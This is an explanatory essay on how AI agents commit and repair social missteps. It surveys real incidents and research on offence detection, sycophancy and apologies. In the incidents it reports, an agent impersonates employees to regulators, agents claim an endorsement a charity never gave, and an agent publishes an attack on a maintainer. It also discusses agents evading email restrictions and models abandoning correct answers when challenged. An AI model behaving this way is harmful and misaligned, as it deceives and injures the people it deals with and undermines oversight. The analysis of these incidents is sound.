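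Mona also sent the police a sketch of the proposed outdoor seating without having seen the street, and the police returned it for revision. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that Mona impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators. The baristas mocked its purchases by displaying the strangest ones to customers on a "Hall of Shame" shelf.

Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the bad orders on Mona's limited memory. Once an old order drops out of the text the model can see, Mona has no memory of placing it. This could explain why Mona ordered too much, and perhaps why it sent the same supplier several emails, but not why it called the problem an emergency.

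Another agent, Luna, which manages a shop in San Francisco, also had a memory failure. It dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of a policy it had written itself (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). An agent that forgets its own rules can't apply them consistently, even if it understands that employees expect it to. In November 2026, Mona was still running the café, which had fewer than ten purchases on most days (Tuutti, 2026, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*).

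### Was missing social knowledge the cause?

These cases show that agents have made serious social mistakes outside the laboratory, or at least that the software allows such mistakes. They are much weaker evidence that the agents lacked social knowledge, because each case has other plausible causes.

The agents' instructions probably explain much of what happened in the AI Village cases. An agent told to do as many kind acts as possible within five days has a reason to choose emails, which are quick to send and easy to count. The instructions can't explain everything, because they also required confirmation from the recipient, and the agents used proof of sending instead. In the Matplotlib case, the personality file encouraged defiance, and nobody has published a test of how the same model responds to the same rejection without that file.

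Some of the anger was about AI rather than manners. Pike might have been pleased, or at worst bored, if a human admirer had sent him the same six paragraphs. Sage's director, Adam Binksmith, wrote in response to Willison that people's reactions had been "more negative than we would have predicted". Binksmith presumably has ordinary human social knowledge, so it seems unfair to conclude from Pike's reaction alone that the agents had less. Norms about messages from agents are new, and people were still arguing about them. Shambaugh made a similar point when he told the agent that Matplotlib's community had been entirely human until a few weeks earlier. Abramov's objection is better evidence of a failure of social knowledge, because it would apply equally to a person who sent hundreds of such notes.

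The apologies and guides suggest that the agents had some of the relevant knowledge. The Matplotlib agent explained what it should have done, and GPT-5.1 explained what was wrong with unwanted kindness. But by then people had already told both agents what the problem was. To find out whether an agent lacked the knowledge or failed to act on it, researchers would have to ask the same model beforehand how a maintainer would react to a public attack, or how a famous programmer would react to an automated thank-you note.

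Nobody can calculate from these incidents how often agents offend people, either. Reporters have little reason to write about an email that a wholesaler answered normally. In the same weeks as its strange orders, Mona arranged the café's electricity and internet, advertised for staff on LinkedIn, and opened accounts with suppliers of bread and pastries. Landymore's article mentions these dealings with other organisations only as background to the mistakes. Offences may also go unreported, since someone who is annoyed by an agent's email may simply delete it.

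Finally, accounts of these incidents can contain errors too. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote AI Digest's day-by-day story of the kindness campaign, and the story carries a warning about possible inaccuracies. In its coverage of the attack on Shambaugh, the technology site Ars Technica attributed quotations to him that he had never written, and it later admitted that they came from an AI tool.

### Should a person approve outgoing messages?

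Willison thinks agents will obviously make mistakes, whatever the cause, and that the real fault in the AI Village emails was sending them to strangers without human review. In Willison's view, a person should decide whether to take up a stranger's time. After the café opened, Willison extended this to any outgoing action that affects other people, and called it unethical to run such experiments without human review.

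Binksmith replied that Sage wants to find out how well agents perform real tasks, such as running a shop or organising an event, and that the agents need to interact with the real world to perform them. He expected the emails to have wasted very little of people's time. Sage therefore chose to prohibit unsolicited email in the agents' instructions. Willison at first thought it would be better to take away the agents' email accounts, but realised that agents with unrestricted use of a computer could open new ones elsewhere. An approval rule has the same weakness if the agent can get around the software that enforces it.

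Approval also costs time. Suppose that a reviewer spends *m* minutes on each message, that a fraction *p* of messages are bad, that the reviewer catches a fraction *d* of the bad ones, and that each bad message would have cost other people *h* minutes. Review saves more time than it takes if

*p* × *d* × *h* > *m*.

The following invented figures assume that a review takes one minute and that the reviewer catches 80% of bad messages.

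| Message | Time a bad one costs other people | Review saves time if the share of bad messages is above |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted thank-you note | 5 minutes | 25%, or 1 in 4 |
| Confusing order to a supplier | 20 minutes | 6.25%, or 1 in 16 |
| Public attack on a named person | 5 hours | 0.42%, or 1 in 240 |

By this measure, a person shouldn't have to approve every routine bread order, but should approve anything about a named individual before an agent publishes it. Shambaugh spent hours on the day of the attack writing a response. The thank-you notes would also have justified a review, and reading the first few would have been enough to stop the campaign. The formula weights everyone's time equally, but there is a good argument for giving the recipients' time more weight, since only the operator chose to run the agent.

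Reviewers will catch some kinds of mistakes more easily than others. "EMERGENCY" in the subject line of an email about napkins is hard to miss. The claim that Heifer had validated a tool would look fine to anyone who hadn't read the charity's replies, and checking it would take more than a minute. People who approve dozens of harmless messages in a row may stop reading them carefully. A reviewer who knows that a message is meant kindly may overlook how it will sound, as the senders of sarcastic emails did.

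Operators could reduce the burden of approvals by requiring them only for riskier messages, such as a first email to a stranger, a public post about a person, or a message sent in an employee's name. The agent could handle routine correspondence with people who have already agreed to deal with it. This rule would have covered the worst incidents, but not Mona's emails to its regular suppliers. A simple limit on repeated messages might work better for those.

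Approval also depends on an operator willing to read the messages. The Matplotlib agent reported comments on its submissions to its operator, who told it not to ask.

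## Can an agent tell that it has given offence?

The agents that sent thank-you notes at Christmas took people's silence as a good sign, although some of those people were probably annoyed. If nobody approves an agent's messages beforehand, the agent can learn that it has offended people only from how they respond, and they often give little sign of it.

### From rebuke to silence

Suppose a team answers factual questions in one line, and an agent writes six paragraphs in reply to one. The table lists ways the team might signal that the agent has broken the norm, roughly from most to least obvious.

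| Response | Example | What else it could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuke | "Please stop posting essays in here." | Hardly anything |
| Correction | "Just the version number is fine." | The person is in a hurry today |
| Mockery | "To summarise my last six paragraphs: hi." | A friendly joke |
| Oblique remark | "Did someone order a manual?" | A joke about something else |
| Emoji | Two people add an eye-roll | They dislike the news, not the length |
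| Change of subject | "Anyway, who's on call tonight?" | The question is settled |
| Silence | Nobody replies | Nobody has read it, or nobody has anything to add |

People often have good reasons to respond subtly to an offence. An open rebuke can embarrass the offender and start an argument, whereas someone who changes the subject can deny having meant anything by it. The group-chat benchmark *SCENE* cites studies of online communities whose members responded to breaches of norms with downvotes, indirect replies and silence instead of correcting people openly.

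Text also hides much of what makes these responses noticeable in person. A speaker who makes a tactless remark hears the silence immediately and can see people glance at each other. In a chat, an offended silence looks the same as nobody being there. Mockery depends on irony, which people recognised in emails only slightly more often than chance.

An agent can learn little from one silence, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that one in ten of its messages offends a stranger, and that strangers react as people predicted in the survey by Rai and colleagues, with 8% confronting the offender and 60% doing nothing. Suppose also that half of the agent's inoffensive messages get no answer, and that one in a thousand of them draws a rebuke. After a rebuke, the probability that the agent gave offence is 90%, but an agent that relied on rebukes would miss 92% of its offences. After silence, the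 probability is 12%, barely above the initial 10%.

### Faux pas in stories

To study whether models recognise offence, researchers first used a clinical psychology test about faux pas, which are remarks that hurt or embarrass someone although the speaker didn't realise they would. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa comes round, calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will get new ones. Jill asks, "Do you like the rest of my bedroom?" Readers must say whether anyone said something they shouldn't have, what it was, and whether Lisa knew the curtains were new. They also answer a question that checks whether they understood the story.

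In *How Well Do Large Language Models Perform on Faux Pas Tests?*, Shapira, Zwirn and Goldberg (2023) gave 14 models ten stories with a faux pas and ten without. A model scored a point only if it answered all four questions about a story correctly. The best models, two versions of Google's Flan-T5, scored four out of ten on the faux pas stories and ChatGPT scored three, while children aged 9 to 11 average 8.2.

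ChatGPT had seemed much better when it could answer the opening question freely. Eighteen of its 20 answers contained the correct one, but all 20 were equivocal. Shapira and colleagues attribute this good impression to the ELIZA effect, named after an early chatbot, in which people read understanding into a fluent reply. When asked which remark was out of place in the harmless stories, most of the models picked one at random or made one up. An agent with this weakness could find an offence in any message it was asked to check.

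A year later, *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4 matched or beat people on several theory of mind tests but did worse than people on faux pas. It correctly answered that Jill would feel hurt, but when asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, it usually replied that the story didn't make this clear. It answered that the speaker had known in only 2 of 349 responses.

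The researchers considered three explanations. GPT-4 might be unable to infer what the speaker knew. It might generate the right answer along with others but be unable to choose between them. Or it might identify the most likely answer but not commit to it, perhaps because its developers had trained it to avoid unsupported claims. When the researchers asked whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or that she didn't, GPT-4 answered every item correctly, which supports the third explanation.

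Llama 2 70B, an otherwise weaker model, beat people on the original test. But when Strachan and colleagues varied how likely the speaker was to know, its advantage turned out to be illusory. It may have tended to assume speakers were ignorant, which is always the right answer in a faux pas story.

In *Applied Theory of Mind and Large Language Models*, Holl-Etten, Schnaderbeck and colleagues (2026) used a longer version of the test. They worded their prompts to discourage rambling because models in a pilot had usually offered several possible answers. GPT-4 came close to human accuracy but still hedged with words such as "maybe" in up to 42% of its answers across the study's three tests. The study appeared in January 2026, but the answers date from November 2023.

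Researchers still cite these old results. *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) reports that most authors are sceptical about theory of mind in language models. It mentions that Llama 2 outscored people but omits the follow-up that explained this result away. Current models would probably find the stories easy, since GPT-4 was already close to human accuracy in 2023, but no one has published scores that would confirm this.

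Even a perfect score would be weak evidence that an agent notices its own offences. In the test, the reader learns that the curtains are new and is asked whether anyone said something wrong. An agent that commits a faux pas is in the position of Lisa, who doesn't know the fact that makes her remark hurtful, isn't prompted to look for a problem, and has only Jill's change of subject to go on.

### Sanctions in a simulated group chat

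*SCENE* (Mateusz Jacniacki and Maksymilian Bilski, May 2026) tests models in this position. A model joins a chat with three or four other members, all played by Gemini 3 Flash, who follow an unstated norm. At each opportunity the model can send a message, add an emoji or do nothing. If it breaches the norm, the members respond with either an open callout, which may include a correction, or one of the five fainter sanctions in the table above.

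The settings include a class discussing exam results, friends planning a trip and a team dealing with a software fault. The 14 norms form seven opposing pairs, so a group might expect one-line answers in one episode and full explanations in another. A model that always behaves the same way will fail with some groups. In half of the possible scenarios, the model first sees another member break the norm and get sanctioned. The researchers ran 200 scenarios five times with each of six models, for a total of 6,000 episodes of up to eight turns.

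They measured two things. The repair rate measures how often a model backs down after a sanction, whether by apologising, withdrawing what it said or changing its style. For one episode, it is

repair rate = sanctions followed by a repair within three turns / all sanctions.

The other measure shows whether earlier examples of the norm help. It is the rank correlation between *X* and *Y* across episodes with a breach. *X* is the number of times members demonstrated the norm before the model's first breach, and *Y* is the share of the model's later actions that were also breaches. If members demonstrated the norm three times before the first breach, and two of the model's eight later actions were breaches, *X* is 3 and *Y* is 0.25. A negative correlation means that models which had seen more examples tended to breach the norm less often after their first breach.

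| Model | Repaired, in episodes with a sanction | Correlation between earlier examples and later breaches |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.3% | −0.33 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.7% | −0.24 |
| Gemma 3-27B | 71.9% | −0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.7% | −0.04 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 62.3% | −0.02 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 57.6% | 0.01 |

Only the correlations for Claude and Gemini differ clearly from zero, and they may not come entirely from learning. If a norm suits the way a model behaves by default, the model will tend to breach it late, after many demonstrations, and rarely afterwards, which produces a negative correlation even if the model ignores the examples. But this should have affected the other four models too, and their correlations are close to zero, so it is probably not the whole explanation.

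Models repaired most often after direct callouts (80.4%) and least often after mockery (61.4%). The researchers suggest that models are less likely to recognise ironic messages as criticism. A model that mistakes parody for friendly banter has no reason to change its behaviour and may join in.

Silence did not produce the lowest repair rate, although it should be the hardest sanction to notice. One of the paper's sample episodes suggests why. In a chat about a software fault, where the norm was to answer briefly, Claude wrote one sentence explaining why the existing tests would miss the fault. Another member then said she would run different tests. The judge, also Gemini 3 Flash, labelled this a sanction by silence because she had ignored Claude's message. Claude then reported the cause of the fault, and the judge labelled that message a repair, although it was longer than the message that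 had breached the norm.

Nothing in this exchange shows that Claude noticed a sanction. The other member's message reads like an ordinary next step, and Claude could have written the same reply if everyone had been pleased with it. The judge identified a sanction because its instructions named the hidden norm and the type of sanction to look for. The researchers would need to know how often models make such a "repair" after an unsanctioned breach to separate noticing from coincidence. They couldn't easily measure this, because members sanctioned at least one breach in over 99% of the episodes that contained any breaches.

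The differences between models are harder to dismiss, since the same judge, Gemini 3 Flash, assessed all of them. It might favour the related model Gemini 3.1 Pro, but Claude still ranked first. The comparison between callouts and mockery is less clear, because the judge found that members used the intended kind of sanction in only 71.6% of episodes with a breach. The study also had no human participants, so it doesn't show what a good repair rate would be, and real groups let many more breaches pass.

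Models showed strong defaults when tested on opposing norms. On average, they complied 99.3% of the time when the group used informal address but only 64.3% when it used formal address. They complied more with groups that wanted elaborate answers (91.3%) than with groups that wanted concise ones (81.7%), and more with groups that expected a written reply (97.1%) than with those that expected only an emoji (82.6%). These defaults matter for detection because an agent with a strong habit will commit the same breach repeatedly. If its colleagues stop complaining after the second breach, the agent loses the clearest signs of offence while it is still repeating the mistake.

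### Signals from real people

Recordings of people talking to a robot avoid the problem of simulated members. *Social Human Robot Embodied Conversation (SHREC) Dataset* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents 403 videos of people with Jibo, a small tabletop robot that speaks and turns towards them. In some, Jibo exchanged personal stories with the user, and in others it coached students in their dormitories or people in their homes. Three trained student annotators marked moments when Jibo behaved well and moments when it behaved badly, for example by interrupting or forgetting someone's name. When it behaved badly, they explained what it should have done instead.

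The researchers then tested 18 models and a person on segments of the videos. Some models received only a transcript, and others also saw images or video. The table shows the best model's accuracy on three tasks.

| Task | Best model | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether the robot made a social error | 55% | 77% |
| Choose the reason for an error from five options | 55% | 63% |
| Choose what the robot should have done from five options | 48% | 54% |

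Most models scored around 50% on the yes-or-no question, which is about chance. When told that an error had occurred, the best models came much closer to the person's score at explaining and correcting it. The wrong answer options came from other segments with different kinds of error, which may have made some easy to rule out. Even so, the results suggest that these models had more trouble noticing a mistake than understanding it. Worked examples raised GPT-4o's score for choosing the reason for an error from 39% to 55%, but its score for detecting errors fell from 50% to 40%.

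Most models that received images saw only 15 frames per segment, so they could miss a brief pause or glance. The labels record what the students considered an error, which may differ from what the user felt. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the newest model in the study, had an accuracy of only 40% at detecting errors. Current models may do much better, but Lee and colleagues didn't test any.

People also signal trouble by asking a speaker to repeat or clarify what they just said. They may ask an open question such as "Sorry?", ask about one part of the remark, or offer their own interpretation for the speaker to confirm. Ignoring such a request can soon lead to a complaint, even though the request itself isn't one. Ngo, Rollet and colleagues (2025), in *Mm, Wat?*, trained a program to detect these requests in recordings of 19 pairs of Dutch speakers describing strange shapes to each other.

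They measured the program's success with the F1 score, which combines the share of requests that it found with the share of its detections that were correct. The program scored 78.9 out of 100 when it used only a language model's representation of the words. The full version, which also used the sound of the voice and features such as pauses and repeated words, scored 94.6. It mostly missed short phrases without a strong cue in the wording or voice, such as "sorry again?", which people would recognise as a request.

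An agent would be unlikely to do as well in a live conversation, because the full version also saw what the speakers said after the request, including the answer, which an agent has to produce itself. The score was 83.6 when the program saw none of the surrounding conversation. About half of the examples were requests, but requests are much rarer in ordinary talk. If they made up 5% of what people said, a program with the same error rates as the full version would report many false requests, and little more than 40% of those it reported would be real. An agent that relied on it would keep explaining things that people had already understood.

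### Frustration in a voice

Voice assistants could in principle hear annoyance that people don't put into words. In *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It*, Luo, Lu and Salam (November 2026) tested eight models that process speech directly instead of reading a transcript. They used synthetic speech to produce four versions of each of 353 tasks, such as maths problems and science questions, combining neutral or frustrated wording with a neutral or frustrated voice.

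When the frustration was only in the voice, no model labelled more than 3.1% of the clips as frustrated. The difference was subtle for people too. Ten human listeners heard excerpts from 50 of the tasks and judged the voice correctly 65.3% of the time, where guessing would have scored 50%. But seven of the models recognised strongly acted anger in 73% to 100% of clips. When the frustration was only in the wording, the models detected it in 40% to 75% of clips, although they were told to judge the voice and ignore the words.

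Luo and colleagues could inspect the internal numbers of two of the models because their developers have published them. A simple classifier using the layers that process sound correctly identified which of two clips had the frustrated voice 67% of the time for one model and 69% for the other. Accuracy fell to 61% for one model and to chance for the other at the point where the models begin to answer. These models therefore picked up some of the frustration but lost much of that information before they answered.

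Neither kind of frustration affected the models' behaviour much. A frustrated voice made no detectable difference to the accuracy of seven models, and an eighth became more accurate. Frustrated wording changed neither accuracy nor style, even though the models often recognised it. The researchers consider this robustness desirable, which is reasonable for a maths problem.

Replying in the same style would be less desirable if the agent had caused the frustration. Someone who repeats a question in an irritated voice may mean that the last answer was wrong or far too long, and an agent that replies in the same style has missed the complaint. The study used single requests, so the models had not caused the frustration. It also used mild synthetic frustration, and real users may be easier or harder to read.

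### Agents that don't come back

An agent can recognise criticism only if it sees it. In *Agents Repair — or Just Reply?*, Zhang, Chu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when one agent challenges another's comment on Moltbook, the social network for agents. They collected the site's posts and comments from three weeks in early 2026 and compared five of its communities with similar ones on Reddit, using Reddit comments written mostly before chatbots became common.

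On Reddit, users whose comments were challenged returned to the discussion in 40.9% of cases. Agents on Moltbook did so in 1.2%. Only 6.4% of Moltbook comments replied to another comment instead of the original post, compared with 66.3% on Reddit. The researchers examined eight cases in which an agent did return, and GPT-5.4 judged that the agent had dealt with the criticism properly in five of them.

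These figures probably overstate the gap somewhat. The researchers found challenges by searching for phrases such as "source?" and "that's wrong". When a language model checked the results, it confirmed 66% of those from Reddit as challenges but only 22% of those from Moltbook. Even the paper's example of an ignored challenge on Moltbook reads as much like an elaboration as an objection, since it begins by listing three things an idea implies for ethical AI. Correcting for false detections reduced the gap in how often challenges received any reply from about 33-fold to about 11-fold.

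In a controlled test, Zhang and colleagues then gave four models the same five claims and had each model respond as the author after someone had challenged the claim. Some versions included the text of the challenge, and others indicated only that a reply existed. Some also included a notification that another user had replied. The researchers counted responses containing phrases such as "you're right", "sorry" or "to clarify". The table shows how many percentage points each change added to the share of such responses, with ranges across three settings of output randomness.

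| Model | Effect of seeing the challenge | Effect of a notification |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +32 to +34 | +4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +34 to +36 | +25 to +34 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +33 to +42 | −7 to −3 |
| gpt-oss-20B | +7 to +12 | +14 to +20 |

Seeing the challenge helped every model, but the effect of a notification varied. GPT-5.4 used such phrases in 40.9% of its responses when it could read the challenge and 7.8% when it couldn't. When the researchers replaced the challenge with a neutral comment of the same length, the figure was 7.3%, so the model was reacting to the disagreement, not just to extra text.

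This is partly true by definition, since a model can't concede a point it hasn't read. The test also required every model to respond, so it can't directly explain why agents on Moltbook almost never came back to reply. It does show that these models often concede or clarify when shown the criticism. The software that runs an agent is therefore a plausible cause of much of the problem. If it never reopens old discussions, or reports only that there are "3 new replies", even a model that is good at recognising offence won't see the criticism.

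A developer can fix this for written criticism by putting the full text of each reply into the agent's context. Silence is harder to detect because it triggers no notification. The agent would have to check its old messages on a schedule and compare its reply rate with other people's. Suppose that a software project answers 70% of submissions within a week, but has answered only 2 of an agent's last 10. If the maintainers treated the agent's submissions like everyone else's, and answered each one independently, it would get two or fewer replies less than 0.2% of the time. The agent still wouldn't know whether it had broken a norm or whether the maintainers ignore all agents, but it would have good reason to find out before submitting again.

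## How can an agent repair a social misstep?

An agent that suspects it has caused trouble has to work out whether it caused a misunderstanding or an offence. A misunderstanding occurs when someone takes words in a sense the writer didn't intend, and the agent can repair it by clarifying what it meant. An offence occurs when someone breaks a norm or threatens another person's face. It calls for an apology, and the offended person may have understood every word. Using the wrong remedy can make things worse. Someone the agent has insulted may hear an explanation as an excuse, while an apology to someone who misread a message doesn't clear up the message.

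### Mending a misunderstanding

Conversation analysts sort repairs by who points out the problem and who fixes it.

| Who points it out | Who fixes it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | Speaker | The agent writes, "This changes the parser, I mean the lexer." |
| Listener | Speaker | The maintainer asks, "Which parser?", and the agent names it |
| Speaker | Listener | The agent can't recall the name of a test file, and the maintainer supplies it |
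| Listener | Listener | The maintainer writes, "You mean the lexer." |

*The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* (Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks, 1977) found that speakers mostly correct their own talk and get the first chance to do so, before anyone has answered. An agent that writes email has an even better chance, because it can reread a draft before sending it.

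Some misunderstandings become apparent only when the other person answers. Schegloff (1992), in *Repair after Next Turn*, gives an example from a civil defence headquarters, where a press officer asks an engineer which ones are closed and which are open. The engineer starts pointing out shelters. The press officer says she means the roads, and the engineer says "Oh!" and starts again. Schegloff calls this third-position repair, because the correction comes third, after the unclear remark and the answer that reveals the misunderstanding. People regularly have a chance to catch the problem up to this point in a conversation, but not later.

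A third-position repair has up to four parts, usually in this order:

1. The speaker opens with a word such as "no" or "oh".
2. If the other person has apologised or made an excuse, the speaker accepts it, for example with "that's okay".
3. The speaker rejects the mistaken reading, as in "I'm not criticising".
4. The speaker says what they did mean, often starting with "I mean". They may contrast it with the mistaken reading, reword it, give details or explain why they said it.

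Speakers leave out the acceptance more often than any other part, because they need it only when the other person has taken their remark as a complaint. In one of Schegloff's recordings, Bonnie says that people keep answering "maybe" to her New Year's Eve party invitation and that it's bugging her. Jim, who hasn't committed himself either, says he is sorry. Bonnie replies, "No, that's okay", and adds that she understands, since the party was a late idea.

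A needless apology from an agent puts a maintainer in Bonnie's position. The maintainer would have to write a second message, such as "No, that's fine, I'm not annoyed, I just mean you need to open an issue first." The apology helps somewhat because it shows how the agent read the first message, but a busy volunteer may not bother to correct a misreading.

Third-position repair works only if the answer shows what the listener understood. *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* (Bensen, 2026) describes a programmer who wanted to abandon a framework for the day and reunify the code with it later. The model replied, "That's the right call today", but then listed the later reunification among the things to rule out. Someone skimming the reply would see only agreement. Bensen showed the exchange to models from ten families, and none spotted the reversal without help. The evidence is thin, because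 Bensen chose the case and was the only judge of the answers, but it suggests that an agent could help by stating how it understood a brief reply. For example, if a maintainer gives permission with the single word "Sure", the agent could reply, "I'll list the other files with this bug and won't change them yet", so that the maintainer can see at once if it has misread the permission.

### When someone asks "Are you sure?"

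An agent also has to respond well when someone else points out a problem. In *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026) tested this in April 2026 with school-style maths problems, where it is clear who is right. They gave five models 2,511 solvable problems and 2,600 unsolvable ones, such as one about rows that each contain −6 crayons. After each answer, they tried three follow-ups: asking "Are you sure?", asking whether the model was sure of its particular answer, and suggesting a different answer, which was always 36 and always wrong.

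The models solved 85% to 98% of the solvable problems, but declined to give a number for only 18% to 45% of the unsolvable ones. From 42% (Phi-4) to 70% (Claude) of their wrong answers to unsolvable problems still mentioned that something was amiss, according to a simple classifier with 75% accuracy. The table shows the results for the solvable problems after a follow-up, with ranges across the three wordings.

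| Model | Right answers kept | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99% | about 5–10% |
| Phi-4 | 97–100% | about 5–10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 12–24% |
| Mistral 7B | 63–92% | up to 62% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 70B | 57–69% | 62–70% |

When asked "Are you sure?", GPT-4o and Phi-4 almost never abandoned a right answer, but they kept about three-quarters of their wrong ones. DeepSeek corrected most of its mistakes but also abandoned many correct answers. Because 95% of its first answers were right, questioning 100 of them would correct about three and spoil about 41. None of the models reliably corrected wrong answers while keeping right ones, which is what a user wants.

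The title's description of Claude as a second-guesser fits only some of the results. On solvable problems, Claude was nearly as steady as GPT-4o, and its correction figures are based on only about 50 wrong answers. Claude was weaker on unsolvable problems, where it adopted the suggested answer of 36 in 1,127 cases. It corrected 34% to 46% of its wrong answers to these problems after the two neutral questions, but only 13% after the researchers suggested 36. GPT-4o showed no tendency to accept the suggestion.

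The figures for Mistral and DeepSeek are somewhat uncertain, because an appendix puts their accuracy on solvable problems after the follow-ups at 40% and 37%, while the rates in the table imply more than 60% for both. Developers have also released stronger models since. Still, the experiment shows that firmness differs from good judgement, and a test that uses only right answers or only wrong ones would not distinguish them.

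### Asking about missing words

People who miss a crucial word usually ask for it. *Pardon?* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, January 2026) tested whether seven speech-processing models would do the same. In one recording, a speaker says, "I like steak the most", and the model has to name that person's favourite food. The researchers replaced "steak" with noise, so that no listener could know the answer. For comparison, they also masked an unimportant word in the same recording. They did this with 1,000 questions from each of two collections, one of short conversations and one of longer, noisier recordings.

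A model scored 1 if it identified what was missing and asked about it, 0.5 for a general refusal such as "I don't know", and 0 for anything else. The table gives the results for the short conversations as percentages.

| Model | Correct when the answer was audible | Repair score when it wasn't |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 99.5 | 63.0 |
| GPT-4o | 91.5 | 25.4 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 82.2 | 6.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 77.3 | 1.0 |

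Qwen2.5-Omni answered most questions correctly when the answer was audible, but almost always made one up when it wasn't. Even Gemini's repair score fell to 11.2 on the longer recordings. Most models did better when the researchers masked a longer stretch of sound around the missing word, so part of the difficulty was detecting the gap.

The half marks make it hard to tell how often the models asked for anything. A model that refused every time without asking would score 50. Gemini's 63.0 means it asked in at least 26% of cases, while GPT-4o's 25.4 is compatible with never asking. The models were also prompted to answer a question about a recording, and the user might not have been able to supply the missing word, so a refusal is more reasonable there than in a live conversation. Inventing an answer is bad in both settings, and an agent that misses the "don't" in "don't send it yet" could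 do damage by guessing.

### Mending an offence

In *Interaction Ritual*, Goffman describes how people restore order after someone has threatened another person's face. The exchange, which he later called a remedial interchange, has four moves. Someone draws attention to the offence, the offender offers something to make up for it, the injured person accepts, and the offender shows gratitude. The offering may be an explanation that the act was unintended, compensation, or some form of self-punishment, such as self-reproach. In the maintainer's case, "Closing. See the contributing guide." is the first move, and a corrected submission could be the offering. The maintainer could accept it just by reviewing the code, and the agent could finish the exchange with "thanks", without needing to write a paragraph about regret.

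Goffman also proposed that the size of an apology should match the size of the offence. In *Are Explicit Apologies Proportional to the Offenses They Address?*, Heritage and Raymond (2016) checked this against 102 apologies. A later paper by Heritage, Raymond and Drew (2019) describes the support they found as mixed. So people don't follow a fixed scale, but an apology that is far too large still makes people wonder what the offender thinks they did.

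An apology can do four useful things: name the act, take responsibility for it, undo the harm and change the offender's conduct. *An Exploration of the Structure of Effective Apologies* (Lewicki, Polin and Lount, 2016) tested six parts of an apology: regret, an explanation, responsibility, repentance, an offer of repair and a request for forgiveness. Participants judged the parts separately and in combination, in some cases as responses to an imagined breach of trust. Apologies with more parts worked better, but some parts mattered more than others. Boing Boing's *How to* (2016) reports that taking responsibility and offering repair far outweighed the other four among the 755 people in the paper's two studies.

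The participants also considered apologies more effective after failures of competence than after failures of integrity. An agent that overlooked a rule in a guide made an error of competence. The agents in AI Village that told charities about an invented endorsement would look dishonest to the people they misled, regardless of what happened inside the models, so an apology would probably be less effective.

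Expressing regret without the other parts of a repair can leave most of the harm in place. The agent that published an article attacking Scott Shambaugh said what it had done and called it unfair, but left the article online. Deleting or correcting it would have helped Shambaugh more than a better-worded apology.

### How people take an apology from a machine

People may react differently to an apology from a machine. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) asked 162 people to compare apologies from a chatbot that had made one of three mistakes. It had misstated the time of a booking, invented a reference to a research paper, or suggested nursing and teaching to a woman who turned out to be interested in engineering. In a bare apology, the chatbot just said "I'm sorry". In an explanatory one, it added how the mistake had happened, and in an empathic one, it acknowledged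 the effect on the user. The chatbot then fixed the mistake in every case.

Participants preferred explanations overall and liked the bare apology least, but they preferred the empathic apology after the biased career advice and had no clear preference after the invented reference. Some felt that attributing the bias to training data was passing the blame.

When people rejected an explanatory apology, 19% complained that it gave unnecessary information and 12% that it made excuses or shifted blame. Some found the empathic apologies patronising, insincere or grovelling. Among those who chose the bare apology, 61% liked that it was short and direct. The study measured which apology people preferred for a fictional user, not whether they trusted the chatbot afterwards. It also didn't test a version in which the chatbot corrected the mistake without apologising, which is what an agent dealing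 with a busy maintainer would most need to know about.

Studies of robots have measured trust more directly. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) reviews this work and lists an apology combined with an explanation among the most effective remedies. It also cites a study in which people trusted a robot more when it tried to fix its mistake, even imperfectly, than when it did nothing. According to the review in *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), apologies, explanations and promises lose their effect as failures accumulate, and trust falls more sharply after a robot breaks a promise than after simpler remedies.

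Promises are especially risky for agents. "I'll read the guide next time" means nothing unless the agent saves the rule somewhere it will look before its next submission. It should save the rule before making the promise, or save it and make no promise.

*How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) found that, within conversations, users were more hostile when the chatbot apologised. Of the apologies, 56.6% only deflected the complaint and fixed nothing. Empty apologies may anger people, but a chatbot may also apologise more to people who are already getting angry. Across chatbots, however, models that apologised more received less hostility, so the data don't show that removing apologies would calm users.

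### Do agents change their conduct after apologising?

An agent's apology does not reliably predict what it will do next. In *From Apology to Action* (2026), Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues had four models play a version of the prisoner's dilemma against copies of themselves. Each player was told how the last round had ended, decided whether to apologise, saw whether the other player had apologised, and then chose to cooperate or defect.

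Scores were penalties. In the standard version, each player received 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, that player received 0 and the other received 10. In one experiment, players who apologised could also take over some of the other's penalty. If player *i* takes over *cᵢ* and player *j* takes over *cⱼ*, player *i*'s penalty changes from *pᵢ* to

*pᵢ* + *cᵢ* − *cⱼ*.

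A lone defector who takes 4 points from the other player ends with 4 instead of 0, and the other player ends with 6 instead of 10.

Claude Opus 4.8 apologised even after both players had cooperated. Mistral Large 3 apologised after the other player had exploited it, yet kept defecting even when its opponent cooperated. When GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro had defected while the other player cooperated, and then offered compensation with an apology, both players went on to cooperate. Compensated apologies from Claude and Mistral did not have this result, so adding compensation to an apology doesn't guarantee better conduct.

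These games involved only copies of one model, so they provide little evidence of how people would respond. But they are a good reason to judge an agent's repairs by its next action rather than its message.

### When is an apology worth making?

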